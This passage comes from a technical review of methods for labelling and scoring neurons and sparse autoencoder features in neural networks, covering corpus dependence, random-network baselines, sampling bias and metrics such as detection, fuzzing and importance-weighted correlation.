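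The third cause is that people are good at seeing patterns. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

A few odd sentences could also have produced the illusion, so the researchers checked for this in the Quora corpus. The most unusual 1% of its sentences produced 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric produced top activations in 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when they left out the most unusual 1% or 10% of sentences.

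The study covered mostly one layer of one model and used one vector per sentence. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the illusion occurs there too. SAE features usually have an activation for each token and are inactive on most text, so the 80% and 2.5 figures don't transfer to them. The researchers' main recommendation, to test an interpretation on more than one dataset, still applies to SAE features.

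### The same neurons in two sets of images

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison for a model that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They used an existing method that labels a neuron with the best match from a list of concepts already marked in the images. They labelled 123 neurons twice, first using about 20,000 images from the ADE20k dataset and then using about 10,000 from the Pascal dataset.

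Sixty of the neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Other differences were minor, such as "plant" and "potted plant". Neurons that respond to two concepts probably don't fully explain the large differences, because the concept from the other dataset usually scored below the method's threshold for a match.

The researchers suspect that explanations differ because the datasets do. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Suppose that in both datasets a neuron activates strongly on 60% of images with dogs (its recall for dogs) and 5% of images without them. Dogs would then account for about 62% of its strong activations in Pascal but only about 6% in ADE20k. Someone labelling the neuron from strong examples might well write "dogs" if the images came from Pascal but probably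 wouldn't if they came from ADE20k, even though the neuron responds to dogs the same way in both.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using images similar to the model's training images. That is a sensible default for a general description, but it wouldn't show what a neuron does on unfamiliar images.

### SAE features on web text and chat

Some evidence suggests that an SAE feature's label can still fit when the corpus changes. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers described a feature of Llama 3.1 8B using RAGTruth, a dataset for studying hallucinations. They judged that the same description also fitted the feature's strongest activations in 10,000 samples from a chat corpus. But this was one feature, chosen because it seemed relevant to hallucination.

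Another approach is to search a varied corpus and check where the top examples come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this for neurons that help predict a particular next word. The researchers searched the Pile, and each set of top prompts came from at least two of its component datasets. They argue that this makes consistent behaviour more meaningful, but concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

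Neither study repeats the BERT test for SAEs. To do so, researchers would label each feature in a random sample twice, once from web text and once from chat, and count how often the two labels agree.

The choice of corpus also influences which features an SAE learns, before anyone labels them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs with the same settings and number of features on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One learned from the Pile and the other from chat conversations. Each accounted for about 81% of the variance in activations on its own kind of data and 74% to 75% on the other kind.

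That gap is modest, but the gap for refusals was much larger. Earlier work had found a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses harmful requests. A single feature from the chat SAE approximated this direction at least as well as 32 features from the Pile SAE combined. The most relevant features in the chat SAE activated at the end of harmful requests, while one of the most relevant in the Pile SAE activated on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Someone who studied only the Pile SAE might conclude that the model has no clear representation of refusal.

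Kissane and colleagues think the reason is that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so a feature for them would have done little to reduce the Pile SAE's training loss. An experiment with artificial data supports this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth type recovered 43%.

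Larger SAEs have more rare features, and these may be harder to label from a corpus other than their training data. Paulo and colleagues found that, in a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE activated no more than 200 times, compared with around 10% in a 16,000-feature SAE. They suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

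A label may also be carried over to a different model, as when researchers train an SAE on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then apply it to the chat version. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tried this with six models in *Feature Drift*. Unexplained variance increased by about 5% when they switched from web text to chat, and by another 2% to 3% when they also switched to the chat model. So the features could still describe most of the activations. But they didn't necessarily activate on the same inputs. On tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

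In a refusal experiment on one of the models, they picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests relative to harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They didn't check any labels, but a label that accurately describes when a feature activates in the base model could easily be wrong for the chat model.

### What an untrained network shows

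Testing whether a label shows that the model has learned the concept, as people often assume, requires comparing the model with one that has learned nothing. Searching more text can't provide that comparison.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE on a one-layer language model with random weights. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers found few sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training had given the trained model a richer structure than the text alone.

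In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues extended this comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones of similar magnitude, trained SAEs on the resulting models, and had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. They scored the labels mainly with EleutherAI's fuzzing test.

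In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which fits the one-layer result. The researchers also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, so the input no longer showed which occurrences were the same word. The control scored close to chance. This suggests labels for random networks succeed because of regularities in the text, which reach the SAE as long as each word keeps a consistent vector.

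A label such as "the word nature" can still be accurate, because a feature in an untrained network can reliably activate on that word. The result shows only that an accurate label doesn't establish that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in untrained ones.

They also found a difference that the scores had missed by measuring how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not grow, so many features responded to just one or a few tokens even in later layers. Researchers could compare labels at a similar level of abstraction, since a label like "sarcastic praise" is harder to get from an untrained network than "the word nature".

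Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their closest match to an ordinary SAE scored 0.88 on automated labelling, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one. But in that version, each feature's decoder direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, and the encoder, which determines when the feature activates, could learn freely.

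Another version is closer to the random directions in the BERT study. It fixed the encoder's directions at random and let the SAE learn only the activation thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Many random directions therefore receive labels that predict their activations fairly well, but the version that nearly matched ordinary SAEs could learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

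### Features of the data or features of the model

More generally, activations are transformations of the input, so they contain patterns from the data whether or not the model uses them. A small model might receive the day's temperature and a shop's ice cream sales, and use them in two separate calculations. If temperature and sales nearly always rise together in the data, a method that looks for a compact description of the activations may find a single "hot day" feature. The label would fit all the top examples and new data from the same source, but nothing in the model would use the combination.

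Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this research, cites a 2024 study in which Braun and colleagues examined the direction along which activations varied most at one point in a model. After the first position in the text, replacing the activation along this direction had no functional effect. An ordinary SAE still used 593 features for this direction, compared with two in an SAE trained to preserve the model's output.

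SAE features also vary between training runs, which makes it harder to treat them as the model's own. Paulo and Belrose report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that two SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different random starting points, shared only 30% of their features. At least some of the other features must depend on the SAE's training as well as on the model.

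One reply is that a feature can be useful without being a basic unit of the model. If a label correctly predicts which messages activate a feature, people can use the feature to search for such messages, even if the model never uses it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubt that SAEs find a model's "true concepts" and are unsure whether such concepts exist. They argue that a decent approximation could still be enough to debug strange behaviour or detect deception. But in their test, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations detected unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests better than SAE features did.

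Another reply is that researchers can check whether the model uses a feature by changing its activation and observing the output. This addresses the worry directly, but a good score on such a test can be misleading. In one standard test of editing facts, SAEs constrained to stay near their random starting directions did about as well (0.73) as ordinary SAEs (0.72). According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, tests that control a specific behaviour using only a few features can distinguish ordinary SAEs from the constrained ones.

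### How wide the comparison should be

Searching more kinds of text reduces the selection bias that comes from a narrow corpus, but Collier and Mahoney warn that a broader comparison may also combine cases with different causes. They think it is unrealistic to expect researchers who study a few cases closely to compare contexts where the causes differ, and would sometimes accept a narrower comparison even if it introduces some bias.

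The BERT study's word counts show that the relationship between a word and a neuron's activation can reverse from one corpus to another. For some words, frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in both of the corpora being compared. The published percentages imply that these trends went in the same direction about 98% of the time for the two corpora drawn from Wikipedia, but only 80% to 87% of the time for the other five pairs. Combining Quora questions with novels would therefore average some trends that go in opposite directions, and a researcher might conclude that a word has no connection to a neuron when it has one in each corpus.

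Pooling two corpora can also fail to broaden the comparison, because nearly all the strongest passages may come from one of them. Suppose each corpus has 100,000 passages and a component's activations follow a bell curve in both, with the same spread but an average half a standard deviation higher in the second. About nine of the ten strongest passages in the combined corpus will come from the second. If the difference is one standard deviation, practically all ten will.

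It is usually better to search each corpus separately, write a label for each and test each label on the other corpora. If the labels agree, a general label is reasonable; otherwise, the researcher can restrict the label, for example to "questions about the meaning of songs, among Quora questions". Collier and Mahoney suggest that quantitative and qualitative researchers may differ less in their belief that causes vary between contexts than in their ability to analyse that variation. Interpretability researchers are well placed to analyse how a component's behaviour varies between corpora.

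This requires more labelling, and a rare feature may have too few examples in some corpora. Someone also has to decide how to divide the text into contexts. The Pile's component datasets are a convenient division, but dividing the text by source wouldn't show whether a neuron works differently in questions and statements, or at the beginning and end of a document.

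## How labels are scored, and when the score repeats the selection

Researchers have to score a label to find out whether it fits new text, including text from another corpus. They give the label and some inputs to a judge, either a person or a language model. The judge predicts how the component responds to each input or decides whether the label fits that input, and the score measures how well the judge's answers agree with the component's real activations. Someone has to choose the inputs, so the same selection can bias both the label and the score.

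### What the judge sees

In the oldest tests, people judge the images that activate a unit most strongly. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, describe a 2015 test in which Bolei Zhou and colleagues showed raters the top 60 images for a unit. If 50 of the 60 depicted lamps, the unit scored 83%. Zhou's group called any unit above 75% an object detector. Other studies give raters a finished label and ask whether it fits the unit's top images.

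*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced scoring by simulation. GPT-4 reads a neuron's label and predicts the neuron's activation at every token of an excerpt. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Random excerpts seldom activate a neuron, so the group also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on a mix of strongly activating excerpts and random ones. Paulo and colleagues call this mixture the standard in the literature.

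Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while the model ran, measured how much the model's output changed, and compared this with the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call this the gold standard in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, but it takes so much compute that the original work mostly relied on correlation.

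In detection, the judge gives a yes-or-no answer about each passage, while in fuzzing the answer is about the words marked in the passage. For fuzzing, EleutherAI draws seven passages from each tenth of the activation range and marks five correctly and two incorrectly. All 70 passages activate the feature, so this version tests whether the label identifies the right words and provides no evidence about text that does not activate it.

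| Method | Judge's task | Score | Inputs sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | Say whether the label fits | Share of inputs that fit | The strongest images |
| Simulation | Predict the activation at each token | Correlation | Five top excerpts and five random ones |
| Detection | Pick the activating passages | Balanced accuracy | 50 activating and 20 silent; 100 of each in a later version |
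| Fuzzing | Pick the correctly marked passages | Balanced accuracy | 70 activating |

Paulo and colleagues also tried two rougher methods. One compares numerical summaries of the label and each passage. The other checks whether a language model predicts the passage's words better when given the label. Both then measure how well the result separates passages that activate the component from passages that don't.

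Cost explains much of the move away from simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features, with the same 70-billion-parameter judge and 100 passages per feature, costs about $590 with detection and at least $3,600 with simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 labels described particular passages. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The two rougher methods had correlations only a little above 0.3. But these ratings don't measure how much other text a label would fit, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a method can catch labels that are too broad.

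### Testing on further top examples

Checking a label on the next ten strongest passages guards against a label that fits the first ten by chance. But the second ten also come from the very top of the activation range. They are just as unlikely to include weak activations, and they can't include a passage that contains the concept but doesn't activate the component. The label "legal text about money" would probably pass this check for the invented component, even though that component responded separately to legal vocabulary and to money.

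Paulo and colleagues found this problem in practice. When they tested labels on passages from the whole activation range, labels written from top examples did worse than labels written from a broad sample and lost accuracy faster as activations weakened. They point out that they would have missed the difference if they had tested only on the strongest passages.

Gale and colleagues approximated the 2015 test on AlexNet, an image classifier, by finding the most common class among the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly. For one unit, 95 of the 100 were Monarch butterflies. Yet across all the Monarch images that AlexNet classified correctly, the unit's most common activation was zero. The published percentages imply about 1,240 such images, so the top 100 contained fewer than 8% of them.

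The unit responded at least a little to all but 5.8% of the Monarchs, so the zeros are less serious than they sound. A more serious objection is that units with nearly perfect scores also responded strongly to many other kinds of image. A test of the top 100 images can't detect this if the other kinds rank just below them.

OpenAI scored labels by simulation and reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had labels scoring at least 0.8. It said that these labels accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", and that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) retested a random 300 of the high-scoring labels. They had GPT-3.5 write phrases that fitted each label, and checked whether the neuron activated on them. They also searched a corpus for text that activated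 the neuron, and checked whether the label fitted that text.

On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the generated phrases, and the labels fitted 50% of the activating text. This report calls the first figure recall and the second precision, but Huang and colleagues use the terms the other way round. One neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to activate on "Thursday" in one sentence and activated in another about Philadelphia. The test counts any activation above zero, so the low precision partly reflects weak activations that the original score rarely sampled.

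Among the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which combines precision and recall. All 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations, so this result doesn't show that the score is useless in general.

The random half of the original test usually fails to expose a label that is too broad, although in principle it should. Huang and colleagues explain why with the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If 0.1% of excerpts contain it, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the wrong label will almost always look perfect.

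### Balanced tests and rare concepts

Detection uses many more silent passages, but they still make up a much smaller share of the test than of ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 activating and 100 silent passages, although less than 0.01% of all contexts are activating.

Suppose a feature activates on 1 passage in 10,000. Using the label, the judge correctly picks 90 of the 100 activating passages and wrongly picks 5 of the 100 silent ones. Balanced accuracy is 92.5%, and about 95% of the judge's picks are right. But in 10,000 ordinary passages, the judge would pick the one activating passage 90% of the time and would also pick about 500 silent ones, so only about 1 in 550 of its picks would activate the feature. If the judge applies the label correctly, the feature's recall is 0.18%, meaning it activates on that share of the passages that fit the label.

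Even if the judge wrongly picks none of the 100 silent passages, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, and recall, the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature, could still be as low as 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 50%, a tester would need about 33,000 random silent passages without any false alarms.

Balanced accuracy is a legitimate score because it doesn't depend on how many passages of each kind the tester includes. But it is a mistake to assume that the proportion of correct picks in the test also holds for ordinary text. Using passages that resemble the concept but don't activate the component makes the test harder, but it still doesn't show how often each kind of passage occurs in ordinary text.

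### Damaging a correct label on purpose

A good metric should give a lower score when a label gets worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, test metrics for this in two ways. They start from a list of the inputs that contain the correct concept. In the missing labels test, they remove about half the inputs from the list at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add random other inputs until the list is about twice as long to imitate a label that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of components in every version of both tests.

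Only 5 of 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the number of inputs with both the concept and strong activation, divided by the number with either), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

The reason is easy to see for a component that activates on 1 input in 10,000 and matches its concept exactly. The expected scores are:

| Metric | Correct label | Half the inputs removed | Twice as many inputs |
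|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Human ratings of the strongest images measure only precision, which can't fall when a label becomes broader. In the extra labels test on real components, precision (which the paper calls recall) never fell. Balanced accuracy, the score used in detection, fell noticeably for only 54% of components, because it can miss extra labels when a component rarely activates. On simulated components that activate on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except precision detected the extra labels.

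The way researchers sample the inputs can make a sound metric unreliable. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of components when they used all the data, but for 60% when they used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones.

The checks add labels to random inputs, whereas a real label that is too broad usually covers related things, such as all animals instead of dogs. The researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got nearly identical results. They regard passing the checks as a minimum requirement. They also tested how well each metric ranked correct labels above wrong ones on components whose function they already knew, such as a classifier's output units. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1. The top-and-random version scored 0.66, and precision scored 0.67.

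### Sampling unequally and weighting back

Medical researchers have a way to select on the outcome without being misled by it. To study a rare disease, they use a case-control study, which recruits people who have the disease and a comparable number who don't, because a random sample would include hardly any patients. In 1951 the statistician Jerome Cornfield showed that such a study can recover the actual risks if the researcher also knows how common the disease is.

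Gary King and Langche Zeng brought the idea to political science in 2001. King had co-written the strict warning against designs in which the outcome never varies, and case-control sampling respects it, because the sample includes both outcomes. Wars are very rare among all possible pairs of countries. King and Zeng recommended collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting for the unequal sampling, which they said could save up to 99% of data collection costs. One of their corrections gives each case a weight:

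weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

The researcher has to know how common the outcome is in the population. That can be hard to establish for wars or diseases, but a labelling pipeline has already computed every activation in its corpus.

In a hypothetical corpus of a million inputs, the 1,000 with the highest activations count as strongly activating. A judge finds the concept in 950 of them. The researcher then draws 1,000 inputs at random from the remaining 999,000, and the judge finds the concept in 5. In the pooled sample, 950 of the 955 inputs with the concept are strongly activating, so recall is 99.5%.

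But each input in the second group represents 999 inputs in the corpus, so the 5 that contain the concept represent about 4,995 inputs that contain it without activating the component strongly. Recall is 950 out of 5,945, or about 16%.

| | Pooled without weights | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 99.5% | 16% |
| Correlation between concept and strong activation | 0.95 | 0.39 |
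| Odds ratio | 3,781 | 3,781 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the concept in the strong group with the odds in the other group. Sampling the groups unequally doesn't change it, which is why medical studies often report it. An odds ratio of 3,781 is strong evidence that the component and the concept are related, but a researcher can't work out recall from it without the group sizes.

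The recall estimate of 16% is based on five inputs with the concept. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of such inputs in the larger group is about 0.16% to 1.16%, so recall could be anywhere from about 8% to 37%, which is still far below 99.5%. If the researcher drew 10,000 inputs from the larger group and found 50 with the concept, the interval for recall would narrow to about 13% to 20%.

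A quick search can save some of that labour. Suppose a keyword search picks out 10,000 of the 999,000 weaker inputs, including 4,000 of the 4,995 that contain the concept. If the researcher judges 100 of the search results and 900 of the other inputs, weighting each group by its size, the standard error of the estimated total falls from about 2,200 to 1,150. Random sampling would need nearly four times as many judgements to match that. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from concept inputs that the search missed, because each one found among the 900 adds about 1,100 to the estimated total.

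Weights also multiply the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks the concept as present in 1% of the inputs that lack it, the random 1,000 will contain about 10 false positives as well as the 5 real cases, and estimated recall will drop from 16% to about 6%.

### Human ratings across the whole range

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Beyond Top Activations*, a study of neuron labels in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They score each label by the correlation between the neuron's activations and the presence of the concept across 50,000 images. Having people judge every image would cost about $600 per label.

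They use importance sampling, which applies the same weighting to individual images. An image's ideal chance of selection is proportional to how much it contributes to the correlation. That contribution depends on whether the image contains the concept. Nobody knows this before the raters see the image, so SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, provides a guess. If q is the chance of drawing an image and p is its chance under random sampling, the image gets a weight of p/q. An image with 20 times the usual chance of selection therefore counts one-twentieth as much.

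The researchers make 20% of draws completely at random, so that every image can be chosen even if SigLIP misjudges it. This also prevents any weight from exceeding 5. The method needs about 13 times fewer images than ordinary random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

The raters, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, false sightings would easily outnumber real ones, even after a majority vote. The study instead uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept is present. If 5% of images contain it, the probability is 15% when two of three raters report seeing it and 66% when all three do. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases. In the main version, SigLIP's estimate replaces the fixed 5%.

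The correction for raters' errors reduces the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3. Together, the two techniques cut the cost about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160 for 1,000 labels. The money paid for three raters to judge 180 images per label, for 100 neurons in each model and five labelling methods. The average correlations were:

| Labelling method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, fixed prior | Transformer, fixed prior |
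|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |

Linear Explanations, which fits its description to the whole activation range, ranked first even though the study limited it to one concept per neuron. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models to write much freer descriptions, but they did no better than the simpler methods. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their focus on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which makes labels too specific, and partly to uneven quality.

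The ranking calls for some caution because Oikarinen and Weng developed Linear Explanations themselves, and the version tested learns its labels from SigLIP's judgements, which also influence the final estimates through the prior. With the fixed prior, Linear Explanations still came first for both models, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant. Its leads over the two methods based on large language models remained significant, so the evidence that it beats them is firmer.

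All the correlations are low. The best average for either model was about 0.25, so the presence of the concept accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in a typical neuron's activation. Neurons often respond to several things, so a single-concept label may be unable to score well. SAE features might score higher.

The savings also depend on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. For neurons whose concepts it identified almost perfectly, guided sampling reduced the average error from 68% of the true correlation to 9%. Where SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error stayed at about 27%. The method therefore helps least with concepts that existing models can't recognise, which may be the ones where researchers most need human judgement.

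### Which components get reported

Researchers also select components. Templeton and colleagues, for example, deliberately picked features that were easy to interpret when they checked how well labels fit at different activation strengths.

Picking the highest scores adds another bias. A simulation score based on ten excerpts is noisy, so the top of a list of 307,200 labels will include some that scored well by chance. Rescoring the top labels on new excerpts would lower their average score even if the test were sound. Some of the errors that Huang and colleagues found may have arisen this way.

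Bills and colleagues also searched for components that would score well. According to Atkinson and Feucht, they started from random directions, wrote a label for each, and adjusted the direction to better match the label's predictions. After several rounds, the directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. The procedure evidently finds directions whose strongest activations are easy to describe. We can't conclude from this score that the labels also fit weaker activations, because the search optimized for it and it hardly samples them.

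Averaging over a random sample of features avoids cherry-picking but can still be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which nearly all features respond to specific pairs of words, while a few uninterpretable features represent everything else. Its average interpretability would be excellent. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it activates.

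The two averages can differ a lot. Suppose 9,900 features each activate on 1 token in 10,000 and have labels that score 0.9, while 100 features each activate on 20% of tokens and have labels that score 0.5. The plain average is 0.90. But on a typical token, about 20 frequent features and one rare feature are active, so the weighted average is 0.52. Someone who reads the labels of the features active on a sentence will mostly see labels that score 0.5.

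In the SAEs that Smith and colleagues trained, features that activated more often tended to be less interpretable. Plain averages showed no clear pattern across types of SAE, but averages weighted by activation frequency did. In earlier work, the team had sampled features equally and left out the rarest ones because those had too little data. Frequency weighting isn't right for every purpose, because a feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour would contribute almost nothing to the average, however badly its label fitted.

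Researchers can instead set one feature at a time to zero, measure how much worse the model predicts text, and choose the features with the largest effect. Delisle and Tan showed that this common way of picking features for closer study has a bias of its own, although it seems to avoid favouring features that are easy to label.

Delisle and Tan studied ten language models and found that, in the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in activations lies along a single direction. A few extremely large values, which have little to do with the meaning of the text, produce this direction. An SAE can represent it with one feature that points the same way, or with several features that point partly that way and whose components in other directions cancel out. Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features tiles.

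A two-dimensional example shows why removing a tile does so much damage. Suppose the dominant direction is the first coordinate and the SAE has to reproduce the point (10, 0). Two features with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with an activation of 10, add up to that point. Setting the first feature's activation to zero leaves (5, −8.7), so the first coordinate is halved and the second, which should be zero, is now large. The model's predictions may get much worse even if neither feature represents anything recognisable.

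Measurements support this explanation. In the four models where Delisle and Tan separated the two effects, the sideways part alone accounted for 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing a top feature. Tiles made up about 1% of the active features in each dictionary, but their share of the total damage was 2 to 66 times their share of the features.

Tiles also change from one training run to the next. In five of the models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no close match in another run, while only 19 to 27 of a random 50 would have had none. A researcher who labels the top 50 could therefore be describing features that mostly reflect how one SAE trained. A tile's label might still be accurate, since these results concern whether features recur. Most of the top features did recur in the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less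 of the variation.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an SAE that is already trained, they got the same result by ranking only the features not aligned with the dominant direction.

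## Varying the input or the component instead of ranking by activation

Reweighting and guided sampling repair a sample that a researcher chose partly by activation. Researchers can also choose inputs by what they contain, whatever the component does on them. Collier and Mahoney's point that selecting on X leaves a linear slope unbiased explains why this helps. In the earlier equation Y = βX + u, where u stands for all the other causes, a choice of cases that depends only on X gives

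E[Y | X, selected] = βX + E[u | X] = βX

because u is unrelated to X in the full population. In the earlier example with normal distributions, keeping the 0.1% of cases with the highest X would leave the expected slope at 0.70, whereas the same cutoff on Y cut it to 0.09.

Choosing passages by X also requires fewer passages when the concept is rare. If 2% of passages are about scams and u has the same variance in scam passages as in others, a sample that is half scam passages estimates the slope as precisely as a random sample about 13 times as large.

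Choosing inputs by category can change a component's apparent precision. The scam component from the first section activates strongly on 22.5% of scam passages and 0.05% of the rest. In a sample of 100 passages of each kind, its expected recall is still 22.5%, but its precision appears to be 99.8% instead of 90%, because scams are much more common in the sample than in the corpus. Estimating precision still requires choosing inputs by activation or weighting the sample to match the corpus.

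The slope is also biased if the choice of inputs depends on u. For example, a researcher who collects only textbook scams, with many capital letters and stories about foreign princes, has selected on several properties at once, and the component may be responding to the capital letters.

### Writing new texts for a feature

A corpus may contain few examples of a rare concept, so researchers often ask a language model to write some. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give a model a feature's label and ask for five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the average activation is higher on the sentences that should activate the feature. This test is lenient. Despite its low recall, the scam component would activate strongly on at least one of five scam sentences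 about 72% of the time, which would usually be enough to pass.

If the sentences don't activate the feature, either the label is wrong or the feature misses cases it ought to cover. To isolate the second problem, Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu left out the label in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they took the ten strongest activating examples from 2 million tokens of text and drew five more at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. Each example included the ten tokens on either side of the activating one. GPT-4.1-mini read the examples and wrote ten new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

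In early trials, the new texts activated the feature less often when the team also gave the model an automatically written label. The team read samples and believes the labels were sometimes too general.

Their most detailed results are for an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. They sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that had enough examples and still activated on at least 90% of their shortened snippets. Most of these had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

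Ten texts give only a rough estimate of one feature's sensitivity. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.85 and the texts were independent, about 13 would score 0.5 or less by chance, but practically none would score 0.2 or less. At least the lowest scores therefore need another explanation. Interpretability scores correlate only weakly with sensitivity (0.24).

Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity. The team compared 29 SAEs, sampling 2,500 features from each before filtering. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the average failure rate roughly doubled. The trend remained after the team controlled for how often features activate. It also appeared in smaller SAEs trained on two models, across seven SAE types, including Matryoshka SAEs, which aim to reduce feature absorption. But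 filtering removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% from the largest ones, so the comparison may not hold for the features left out.

GPT-4.1-mini may have written poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. At least some of the annotators were on the team.

| Text being judged | Number | Result |
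|---|---|---|
| Generated text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples; one "unrelated" |
| Another real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Text generated for a different feature | 16 | All "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

This is good evidence that the failed texts look right to people, but they may still lack what the feature responds to, which could be a detail that neither the annotators nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed. For example, the feature that responded to "Hates" in film titles would probably score badly if the writer took the pattern to be verbs in titles.

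High scores have a different weakness, because the generated texts imitate examples that came mostly from the top of the activation range. If a "legal contracts" feature doesn't activate on tenancy agreements, the generated texts will probably include none, and the feature could still have a sensitivity of 100%.

Test text generated from the label won't necessarily include tenancy agreements. A model asked for "legal contracts" may produce ten formal commercial agreements because it interprets the term the same way the labeller did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used models from different companies to write the labels and the test sentences, which may make such shared interpretations less likely. Researchers can reduce the problem further by listing kinds of contract before generating any, and by adding real contracts from sources that the labeller never saw.

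### Changing one thing at a time

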